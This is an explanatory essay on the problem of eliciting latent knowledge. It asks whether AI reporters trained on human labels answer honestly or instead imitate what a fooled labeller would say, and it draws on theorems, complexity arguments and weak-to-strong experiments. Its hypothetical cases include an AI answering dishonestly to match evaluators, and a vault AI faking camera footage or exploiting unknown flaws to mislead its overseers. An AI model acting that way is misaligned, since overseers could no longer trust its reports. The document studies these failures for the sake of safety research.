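In June 2021 Christiano asked whether the two-head proposal would help here too. In the case of looking up labels, the honest head made up for the bits needed to specify it because it pinned down how people use language. A human simulator that contains the whole human world model W can do the same. W supplies most of what the learner needs to predict how people answer, so requiring W to agree with the people in the world model also saves bits. Since both systems get this saving, the comparison reduces to whether c or W takes fewer bits to specify given W′.

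W′ should make W easier to learn because both models describe the same world. For example, a learner could skip every candidate for W that doesn't make roughly the same predictions as W′ about ordinary footage. Christiano also suggests that people may acquire their world models by looking for simple ones that predict everyday experience well. If so, searching for simple world models is a good way to find W. Choosing a correspondence for its own simplicity has no such advantage, because there is no reason to think that simple correspondences lead to human-like world models.

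On the other hand, W′ and c together mostly determine W. Specifying c could therefore be a compact way of describing what people believe, in which case it would save at least as much complexity as it adds. Christiano thought it very plausible that the human simulator was simpler, but he said that his argument felt shaky and that someone should work through specific examples.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* is one such example, and it argues more firmly that the human simulator is easier to learn. Xu reasons that the system must learn the true rules to make predictions and the human world model to understand the questions, so working back from the block counts takes very few extra bits. But a direct translator can understand a question about soup if it has the concept, without knowing how likely people think soup is to spread. In Xu's grid, those expectations include a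 probability for each thing that soup might do, while translating "still" only requires checking that no cell changes between steps. The direct translator could easily be shorter in that case.

### A dictionary that grows with the predictor

Christiano and colleagues discuss this opposing intuition in the ELK report. A human simulator has to specify the entire human model, including how its concepts relate to one another, whereas a direct translator needs only a dictionary that matches each concept to its counterpart inside the predictor. If the dictionary is shorter, developers could favour honesty by penalising complexity. Training would then minimise the error on the questions plus a complexity penalty, and since neither reporter makes errors, the penalty would determine which one is learned. Some familiar techniques have roughly this effect, such as weight decay, which pulls a network's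 parameters towards zero, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has changed much.

The human model has a fixed size, but the dictionary grows as the two ontologies become more different. As an invented example, suppose people use 2,000 concepts and describing how each relates to the others takes 60 bits. The human model then takes 120,000 bits. If each dictionary entry takes 20 bits, the dictionary takes 40,000 bits and the direct translator is much simpler. If the predictor's concepts are so unfamiliar that each entry takes 100 bits, the dictionary takes 200,000 bits and the human simulator is simpler.

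Christiano and colleagues illustrate the growth with a reporter that must report how many people are in a room. The predictor might work with rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and each step down plausibly makes "person" harder to define. They admit that the example isn't realistic and that physics has only finitely many layers. The growth may also be slower than it looks, because a translation that has defined molecules in terms of atoms can reuse that definition wherever molecules come up. They are more concerned about a messy mismatch that doesn't line up in layers. Existing neural networks are already complicated enough that a translation could be long.

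Developers could strengthen the penalty by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The direct translator then needs only a few dictionary entries, while the human simulator, according to Christiano and colleagues, still needs the whole human model. With the numbers above, the break-even point for one entry rises from 60 bits to 120,000. But the researchers see no upper bound on how complicated even one entry could become, so their counterexample still holds.

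As predictors grow, a complexity penalty could therefore go from favouring the direct translator, while the dictionary is short, to favouring the human simulator, once the dictionary is long. Developers could find that the penalty worked well on small systems and then apply it to a larger one where it did harm, which they could not detect from the training error. The penalty also helps only if the human simulator has to include its own model of a human. If the predictor already models people and the reporter can use that part of it, copying human inference adds only a short pointer to the reporter, and the penalty favours copying from the start.

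### Models that learn from human text

Language models are first trained to predict large amounts of text, mostly written by people. This stage, called pretraining, seems to resolve the worry about dictionaries. A network trained on millions of sentences about trees doesn't need to construct the concept "tree" from cells or atoms. Its ontology might include ours, in which case c would be close to zero. How closely the concepts in trained networks match human ones is an empirical question with its own literature.

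However, the same text is full of people drawing conclusions from what they see, and a network that predicts it well has to learn how they do so. P and O therefore take few extra bits to specify too. The relative likelihood of the two heads depends on the difference between their lengths in bits. Suppose pretraining cut the honest head from 10,000 bits to 100 and the copying head from 1,000 to 10. Both would be trivial to learn, but the copying head would still be 2^90 (about 10^27) times as likely.

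Pretraining may remove the difference altogether. A developer can ask a language model for the truth, or for what someone watching the footage would think, and each request takes about a dozen words. If the difficulty of learning each reporter depends on something like the length of its request, the two are about equally hard to learn, and small features of the training set-up could decide which one training produces. The meaning of "true" is also hard to learn from human text, since the statements people call true are mostly the ones they believe. A reporter that had learned "true" to mean "what people believe" would be a human simulator.

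Recent work on imitation suggests that larger models predict people's reactions better. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes versions of Google's Gemma 3 trained to imitate users of an AI assistant, including the ratings they would give. The predicted ratings matched real ones steadily better as model size increased from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. The largest version came close to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a bigger model that was given only a prompt. If a prompt is enough to get respectable predictions of people's ratings, a model already has much of what it needs to copy people before anyone trains a reporter. However, rating an assistant is a different task from judging what happened in a vault.

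Imitating someone who has less information than the model may be harder. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) examines models playing characters who hear speech in a language they don't understand. Some characters deny understanding a line and then use its content. A human simulator faces a similar task, since it has to leave out everything the predictor has inferred about the tampering. If that information tends to leak into its answers, honest answers have some advantage. But in the same study, leakage fell by about 40 percentage points across four models when the prompt included a few examples, and a reporter in training would see far more examples.

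Pretraining also helps less with knowledge that a system acquires elsewhere. The vault's predictor learns from camera footage and may discover something about transistors that no text describes. Christiano and colleagues thought language models might think mostly in human concepts, but might also do some of their thinking in quite alien ones and become harder to understand as they surpass people.

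### Whether honesty is the natural generalisation

Many researchers expect the opposite. In 2021 Christiano wrote that he had discussed alignment with machine-learning researchers for seven years, and that a large fraction of the optimists expected sufficiently capable models to generalise to honest reporting. They hope that reading off the predictor's conclusions is easier than working out what a person would conclude from the footage. Christiano and his colleagues also found this plausible at first sight.

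Research on language models suggests that part of the dictionary is easy to find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, that larger models do this better, and that researchers can recover information related to truth from a network's internal activity. But the paper also concludes that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. So even if a short dictionary makes honest answers available, the system may still give other ones.

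Whether training prefers simple solutions depends on how simplicity is measured. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), named after an idealised method of prediction that gives simpler hypotheses more weight, points out that any predictor has a simplicity bias relative to some way of measuring description length. An argument that one reporter is simpler therefore has to specify the measure. The human simulator is simpler if the measure gives "what a person would say" a one-bit name, and the direct translator is simpler if "what is the case" gets that name instead. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* notes that researchers often use the size of a neural network's parameters as a stand-in for description length. That measure could rank the two reporters differently from a count of bits.

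Occam's razor is not enough to justify optimism either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that classical learning theory proves a link between good generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models. Recent explanations of why neural networks generalise rely instead on the simplicity of individual models, which has no proven link to generalisation. So even if a network reliably found the simplest reporter, no theorem would guarantee that this reporter was right about faked footage.

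Experiments can test whether description length predicts what networks learn. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat training as an attempt to minimise the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and to correct its predictions for every label. The description of a given rule has a fixed length, but the corrections take more bits as the number of labels grows. A network trained on little data therefore learns a simple rule that predicts fairly well, and with more data it switches to a longer rule that predicts better.

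Marty and colleagues test this with images of handwritten digits, asking a network whether each digit is smaller or greater than 5. The network can use the digit's shape; its colour, which is simpler but less reliable; or small watermarks, which predict the label very well but take many bits to memorise. They report that networks moved between these clues in the order their theory predicts. With more data, the networks switched from colour to shape and, in other conditions, from shape to watermarks, which fail in new environments.

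In Christiano's example, the honest head starts 9,000 bits behind. Under their formula, no amount of data closes that gap, because the two heads predict correct labels equally well. If the honest head predicted each label better by even a hundredth of a bit, 900,000 labels would be enough. The formula may not apply to a reporter attached to a large predictor, since the digit experiments involved much smaller choices.

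*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests the related idea that networks favour true answers because errors are hard to compress. Krestnikov trained small language models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and all the wrong ones his error generator could produce. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

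When the errors were random, the largest model in this comparison, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of all four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The models showed no preference for truth over a coherent falsehood. A human simulator's errors are also coherent, because it consistently gives the answer that the footage suggests.

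Krestnikov's attempt to confirm the explanation failed. If compression were responsible, networks should favor the truth more strongly when the false rule takes longer to describe. But when he raised the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, the correct share at 86 million parameters fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The networks also favored the truth over the simplest false rule in this series, which they did not do with the other coherent rules, and he has no tested explanation for this. His networks learned arithmetic from contradictory answers, which is very different from training a reporter on correct ones. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any forecast, optimistic or pessimistic, that ranks two reporters by how many bits they take to describe.

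## Why training data cannot show which one was learned

Arguments about simplicity are inconclusive, and more data may not settle which reporter the vault's owners have. Data can favour one reporter over the other only where the two predict different labels. This happens where the labeller and the predictor reach different conclusions, and the label then records the labeller's conclusion. The data therefore tend to favour the human simulator or neither reporter.

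### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Suppose, as an illustration, that the direct translator takes 5,000 fewer bits to specify than the human simulator. This is more favourable to the direct translator than Christiano's 2021 figures, in which the honest head was longer. Suppose also that each reporter gives 99% probability to the answer it favours and 1% to the alternative. Encoding a label takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the reporter gave it, so a label that matches the reporter's favoured answer takes about 0.01 bits and one that doesn't takes about 6.6.

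| Label | Cost to the direct translator | Cost to the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Wrong because a fake fooled the labeller | 6.6 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Wrong because the labeller pressed the wrong key | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |

Each fake that fools a labeller adds about 6.6 bits more to the direct translator's penalty than to the human simulator's, so about 750 of them cancel the direct translator's 5,000-bit advantage in simplicity. That advantage is fixed, while the number of mistakes grows with the data, so the error rate needed to cancel it falls from one in 1,300 with a million labels to one in 1.3 million with a billion.

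Lowering the direct translator's confidence would not avoid this. At 90% confidence, a wrong label would add only 3.3 bits to its loss, but a million correct labels would add about 152,000 bits instead of 14,500.

Neither reporter can predict when a labeller will press the wrong key, so these random slips affect both equally and leave the 5,000-bit gap unchanged. Developers can also reduce the effect of slips by collecting more answers and taking the majority. If three labellers each slip independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three watch the same faked feed, all three will answer "yes". *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that repeated sampling can overcome noise in human answers, but that the only way around a systematic error is to ask different questions.

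Whether a mistake is random depends on what the learner can observe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives an example in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a second presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Once, she slips on a banana peel on the control-room floor and presses the button when the object is a scarf. Nothing about strawberries explains that label, but an AI that knows about the peel can predict it better than one that doesn't. A reporter that only simulates human inference from the webcam would miss this, while one that predicts what this particular labeller will do could pick it up. A more capable system may find patterns in mistakes that looked random to a weaker one.

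### When the labels are perfect

If every label is correct, the two reporters tie, and adding more correct labels of the same kind changes nothing.

Developers normally check what a model has learned on held-out data, meaning labelled examples kept out of training. This works well for detecting whether the model has memorised its training examples, but it fails here because the same people label both sets. Suppose a test contains 1,000 examples, and a good fake fooled the labellers in 10 of them. The direct translator agrees with 990 labels and the human simulator with all 1,000, so the test ranks the human simulator higher. If the developers remove the 10 mislabelled examples, both reporters score 100%.

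A test can tell the reporters apart only if it includes cases that fool the labellers and has answers from a source those cases don't fool. Researchers can set this up in an experiment by withholding some of what they know from the labellers, but the vault's owners can't, because they built the reporter for cases where they have no better source than the labellers.

### Two theorems about fallible evaluators

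Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem. Their main example is a system that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the developers want the system to later judge adversarial code, whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to detect. Even if every training label is right, the system may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct.

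In the general version, an agent receives a question and some information and gives one answer. An evaluator, who may have different information, works out which answer is most likely to be true. The agent gets one point if its answer matches the evaluator's and none otherwise. An honest agent gives the answer that is most likely according to its own model of the world, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator believes. The evaluation simulator is a broader version of the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

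The theorems concern robustly capable agents, which keep choosing the highest-scoring answers when circumstances change. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a weather-reporting AI whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the AI's score depends on the actual weather, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements or from how windy it usually is.

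Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given the agent's information, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the agent's information implies a 95% chance that a program has a bug and a 90% chance that the engineer will pass it. Answering "correct" earns 0.9 points on average, and answering "faulty" earns 0.1, so a robustly capable agent answers "correct". The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that a robustly capable agent must have an accurate model of its environment. The agent's own model therefore gives the bug a high probability, so its answer is dishonest as well as probably false.

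Under this theorem, one learnable mistake is enough to rule out an honest reporter, whereas the bit-counting illustration needed about 750. One is enough because the theorem assumes that the agent always gets the best possible score and that training doesn't favor simplicity. Real training often ends slightly below the best possible score, so a few learnable mistakes needn't rule out an honest reporter.

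In another respect, the theorem is more lenient than the bit count. Suppose the engineer misses a certain kind of bug 40% of the time. This isn't a learnable mistake by the theorem's definition, because she catches the bug more often than not, so "faulty" is still the best single answer. But a reporter that outputs probabilities can still use the pattern to reduce its loss. If it gives the wrong label a 40% chance, its average loss is about 1 bit per example, compared with about 2.7 bits for a reporter that gives the correct label a 99% chance.

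Theorem 5.2 applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues compare a scoring rule that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. In training, the same answers earn full marks under both rules. An agent that always seeks agreement with the evaluator therefore does perfectly in training but gives false answers wherever the evaluator is wrong. If the training process does not favor one capable agent over another, it may produce this one.

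### What the theorems leave open

Friedl and colleagues call a training process indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. They assume that training is indifferent between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator, and it follows almost immediately that training may produce the simulator. The theorem does not give a probability for that outcome.

The proof also doesn't apply to a training process that reliably favours honest agents, since such a process isn't indifferent. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, ruling out any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour and is certain to produce an honest agent. But a process can score agents purely on their behaviour and still favour one of them through its inductive bias. The proof does establish that correct feedback during training doesn't by itself guarantee honesty.

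The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers share one set of variables, so they don't cover ontology mismatch. They therefore can't show that unfamiliar concepts make an evaluation simulator more likely, or that a correct translation exists. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's model of the world.

Theorem 5.1 has further conditions of its own. It holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision and the agent's answer does not affect anything that influences its score. A reporter whose answers determine which plan the vault carries out would break the second condition if its score depended on how the plan went. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic.

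More hopefully, the same paper shows that if an agent is capable enough and its information settles the question, its honest answers are true. Even an agent with poor information does best by answering honestly when an infallible judge scores it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen to judge offside. If an infallible video review rewards every correct call after the match, he does best by making the call he considers most likely to be right. The vault's owners have no infallible review, but they could look for labellers who know more than someone watching the footage.

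### Labels from the person who set the trap

Someone who has tampered with a camera knows that its pictures are fake, so Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the viewers. The operator, rather than the viewers, then labels what happened.

In a hypothetical case, a camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. A viewer who suspects tampering happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the feed is real. A reporter that imitates the viewer now gets the label wrong while the direct translator gets it right, so the data favour the honest reporter for the first time.

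The counterexample is a reporter that uses the same human concepts as the viewer but reasons more thoroughly. It checks all hundred vulnerabilities, finds that the plan uses number 9, and gives the operator's answer. It fails to spot a trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator also gets the label wrong, so the two reporters again perform equally well on the training data.

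The two reporters give different answers once the vault's AI exploits the fact about transistors that no person knows. Checking every vulnerability that people could think of doesn't help, because this one isn't among them. Predicting what a human operator would say doesn't help either, because a person could have carried out the same actions only by chance and would have been as surprised by the result as anyone watching. The operator's labels do rule out a reporter that copies the oversights of an ordinary viewer, but they don't rule out one limited by what people as a whole understand.

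### Labellers with AI assistants

People might be able to learn about transistors from AI. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that speed up "doing science", their term for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding, from reading books to running experiments. These assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. One proposed safeguard is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Debate and similar methods rely on breaking hard questions into parts that people can check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works. An operator with honest assistants could then use tricks that no unaided person would have thought of, and label them correctly.

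In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, the predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, and assistants might not be able to pass on the same knowledge to people with a similar amount of computation. They compare a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would take much more computation to train.

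The goal is a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without any safeguards, since developers would otherwise have a reason to do without it. With so little extra computation, people may never learn some of what the predictor has learned. A reporter that answers using the best model people can reach would match every label and still miss a trick that depended on what only the predictor had learned.

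This counterexample would no longer be convincing if developers were willing to spend much more. Christiano and colleagues also accept that someone might find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

It is generous to assume that the AI assistants work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people use AI-assisted protocols to check AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the related concern that optimisation pressure on AI agents doing alignment research tends to leave the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the same happened with labels, AI help would remove the obvious errors and leave the systematic ones. The overall error rate would fall, but the number of labels favouring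 the human simulator might hardly change.

### Searching for a better human model

Imitative generalisation is based on the idea that people might be able to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, without having to discover it through science. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which describes work done with Christiano at OpenAI, explains the idea using photographs of dogs.

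Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some of the huskies in a new, unlabelled set are on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half contains many white pixels. A neural network could easily learn the rule about pixels, whereas people would find the rule about dogs far more plausible. Imitative generalisation uses their sense of what is plausible to choose between the rules:

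1. Search for the best set of written instructions, z, for labelling photographs. The score of z is log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z). The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions, and the sum measures how well people who follow them would predict the known label yᵢ of each photograph xᵢ.
2. Give the highest-scoring instructions to people, who use them to label some of the new photographs.
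3. Train a model on these labels and use it for the rest of the new photographs.

Asking people to judge every candidate would take too long, so other models learn to predict those judgments during the search. The final model doesn't have to work out how a rule learned on snow applies to grass, because people have already applied it to photographs of both.

For the vault, z would be a change to the human world model. Christiano and colleagues hope that a search could find the best change using about as much computation as it takes to train the predictor. A person who adopted that change would know what the predictor had learned about transistors through gradient descent, even if science had not yet discovered it, and could operate the vault and label the results using that knowledge.

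The method fails if the best model omits the concepts people need to answer the questions. Ideally, z would add an account of transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the model that best predicts the footage may contain neither concept. A person using it could say what the camera would show but not whether the diamond was in the room. The word "diamond" could also remain in the model but refer to something else, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices.

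Written instructions may be impractically long, especially for something like protein folding, so *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes explaining what its parts detect. In the dog example, a note that calls the snow detector a husky detector would fit the labelled photographs perfectly. People could reject the note if they saw that snow alone activated the detector, but only because they already know what dogs look like. If the network has learned something that nobody understands, people may have no way to tell a correct note from an incorrect one that fits the same data.

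Christiano and colleagues think there is some hope. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and hand us the program. Working out its rules without the code might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might recognise within a few years which parts correspond to the familiar world. The researchers want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence in any such model, but they can't yet do so. A search for a reporter whose answers merely seem right could find a human simulator again. They conclude that better data won't be enough in the worst case, and turn to penalties on the reporter.

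### Keeping mistakes within a margin

Each of these schemes would also have to handle labelling errors. Christiano and colleagues think that errors are easier to deal with than the tie between the two reporters. A training process that favoured the honest reporter on perfect data would also tolerate a small number of mistakes, like the 750 in the earlier illustration. They suggest several ways to keep errors below that number.

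One proposal is Christiano's earlier rule of penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than another. Honest answers are then not penalised in cases where people are unsure. The rule works badly for probabilities, because if the diamond stays in place, nobody can say for certain that a forecast giving it a 10% chance of staying was wrong. Christiano and colleagues would avoid this by having the predictor generate specific outcomes and asking the reporter about each one. But the rule does not protect against a good fake, because a person watching it is confident that the diamond is there.

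For confident mistakes, they propose training an AI critic to point out how a judgment might be wrong. The critic only has to make the labeller unsure enough to leave the example out, not prove that the feed is fake. This works as long as enough confident labels remain. They expect the critic's task to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both what happens and what people will think happened.

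However, a sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything, and Christiano and colleagues rely on methods like debate to prevent this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate may not work because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten critics trained on the same data might all overlook the same fake, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts. A critic may also struggle to explain its objection if the trick depends on something people have no concept for.

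Needing fewer labels would help too. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, the error rate only has to be well below 1 in 10,000, whereas a billion labels without a mistake would require a rate of about one in a billion. But one common way to learn from fewer examples is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor, which could favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues also think the honest reporter may need a lot of data, because it is complex in the hardest cases.

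Developers could also focus on the most harmful labels. If they have some situations in which the two reporters disagree, they can estimate which training examples push the answers towards the human simulator's, then check those labels more carefully or throw them out. This requires a way to find such situations, but not correct labels for the whole training set.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* instead proposes a form of debate that can withstand some human errors. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, argue for and against a claim. People answer the smaller questions on which Alice's argument depends, but Bob may overrule a small fraction of their answers. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't rest on a few answers that might be wrong.

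It is hard to decide which questions to measure the error rate over. Even if people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, the debaters may steer the argument towards unusual questions that fall almost entirely within that 1%. One commenter asked how anyone could check the error rate without knowing the right answers. The reply was that a team with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison.

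### The labeller as part of the best explanation

Yudkowsky sees a deeper problem with learning from labels. In his example, a farm grows a strawberry, one person puts it on a pedestal, and another sees it, classifies it and presses a button. The developers want the AI to learn about the strawberry. But a concept closer to the button predicts the labels better, because it accounts for everything earlier in the chain, including anything that went wrong after the strawberry was grown. A realistic plastic strawberry would get the button pressed, and so would a small robot that ran over and pressed it. Arbital concludes that, in the limit of advanced intelligence, the best classifier of the labels will always take into account the person who gives them.

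Letting the AI run experiments would make the problem worse. It might make a plastic strawberry to find out whether "strawberry" means the fruit or whatever the labeller takes for one. The labeller would mistake it for a real strawberry and press the button, giving the AI evidence for the wrong meaning. Forbidding the AI from using its model of the labeller might not work, because it could learn a definition of "strawberry" complicated enough to include her reactions. The failure might also appear late, if the AI understood strawberries during development but came to understand the labeller's psychology only afterwards.

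Christiano and colleagues would agree that the best classifier models the labeller if the data contain mistakes that it can predict. On a finite set of correct labels, though, that classifier only ties with one based on the strawberry alone. They acknowledge that Yudkowsky may mean the classifier that would do best if the training data were extended, since predictable mistakes could eventually appear. Arbital says the problem doesn't seem impossible for machine learning, and suggests keeping everything the algorithm infers about the labeller in one part of its model, or limiting the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough.

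How much the data have to improve depends on how much simpler the honest reporter is. At about 6.6 bits per mistake, an advantage of 5,000 bits outweighs about 750 mistakes, but one of 50 bits outweighs only seven. Christiano and colleagues say it is very hard to predict whether imperfect data will be an obstacle without knowing how large this advantage can be.

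## Experiments on whether models copy their labellers' errors

Researchers can test whether a model copies its labellers' errors by hiding some correct answers from the labellers, training the model on their labels, and comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. In 2021 Christiano proposed an experiment of this kind to test whether a model that answers honestly on questions people can check also does so on questions they can't.

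### A grid with one cell left out

His main example is a language model that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. People ask it in English about the grammar of French sentences, the literal meaning of words, and the author's tone. The trainers have a grammar book and a dictionary but can't judge tone, so they train the model to answer only the first two kinds of question.

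| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses this knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model answers questions about it accurately | Trained | Trained | ? |

Bilingual speakers then grade the answers about tone. Christiano suggested comparing these answers with those of a second model that was trained on tone, because some kinds of question are harder than others.

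The top row matters because it rules out ignorance. If the model relies on tone to predict the next word, bad answers about tone mean that it has inferred the tone but isn't reporting it. It might also be that the model hasn't learned what sort of answer people want, so Christiano added a third row, in which trainers reward answers about tone for being plausible. Someone who reads no French can still see that a definition of *en colère* doesn't answer a question about whether the author is angry or sad. A model that passes enough of these checks either answers truthfully or invents convincing answers, and he hoped that truthful answers would be easier to learn for a model that already had to give them in the other two columns.

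He guessed that the experiment would fail without the third row, and thought a strong positive result was about as likely as not. One commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80% and worried that rewarding plausibility would mostly make the remaining errors harder to spot.

Christiano deliberately kept the number of columns small because the situation he cared about has only a few big steps, such as from questions people answer quickly to questions that need careful thought, and from there to questions people never get right. He didn't expect models like GPT-3 to work out what people wanted to hear, so if they failed the test, he thought the cause would probably be more mundane.

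Nobody appears to have published results from running the grid in this form. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make lying models honest, and general anti-deception training and prompts that encourage honesty worked best. This tests whether dishonesty can be repaired, which leaves open whether honesty spreads by itself to a new kind of question.

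### Strong students and weak supervisors

OpenAI researchers tried a different substitute for the human labeller. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model to label data for a larger one. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for some task, and let it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
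2. Train a larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it can do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the larger model's best performance the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that repeated all its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would also be right 60% of the time and recover none of the gap.

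The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

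Students were regularly more accurate than the labels they learned from, but they also copied some of the labels' mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor, and this rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both are wrong on at least 10%.

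Copying increased with training time. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the preference task and about 15 more on the language tasks. This isn't possible in practice, because finding the best moment requires correct labels. We would expect this pattern if the task itself is the easiest thing to learn from the labels and the student learns the supervisor's errors later. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly.

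Increasing the student's size had the opposite effect. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes and their training wasn't stopped early. Burns and colleagues warn against treating this as good news for the vault's owners, because their large models' earlier training had done little to push them to learn how small language models go wrong, while training on human text will strongly push a future model to learn how people go wrong.

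They also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for sticking to its own confident predictions when the labels contradict them. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. With small students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

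One test suggests that students in ordinary training often represented the correct answer internally even when they gave a wrong one. On some of the language tasks, the researchers took students trained on weak labels and fitted a simple classifier to their internal activity, using correct labels. The classifier reached 78% accuracy, noticeably more than the students' own answers. The same classifier fitted to models without that training reached 72%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the internal activity, even as it taught the students to repeat some of the errors. Because the classifier learned from correct labels, not all of its advantage can be attributed to what the students had already learned.

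These results therefore involve some real copying by models that could have done better, but little or no world-model mismatch. The supervisor and student had the same general architecture and pretraining data, and the language tasks concern everyday matters that people often write about.

### Patterned mistakes, random mistakes and mistakes given away

The bit-counting argument predicts that a model will learn its labellers' mistakes only if they follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues tested this in a controlled setting by training simple classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. One classifier, the supervisor, could use only some of the features. The other, the student, could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly.

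The student came very close to copying its supervisor. It was hardly more accurate than the supervisor and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough of them to bring the accuracy down to the same level. The student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student filtered out the flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

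This directly shows the difference between random slips and systematic label errors. It agrees with Krestnikov's results, in which arithmetic networks favoured correct answers over random errors but not over errors that followed a coherent false rule. Further tests on the language datasets kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. When the wrong labels were those of the longest questions, a very easy pattern to learn, students learned the errors much faster than those of a real weak model. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

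In the most extreme test, the researchers made the weak supervisor trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each question that gave its verdict as the asker's opinion and invited the student to give its own. Students recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the extra reward for confidence, they recovered about 80% on the original tasks but under 5% on average in this test, though the reward still helped on several tasks.

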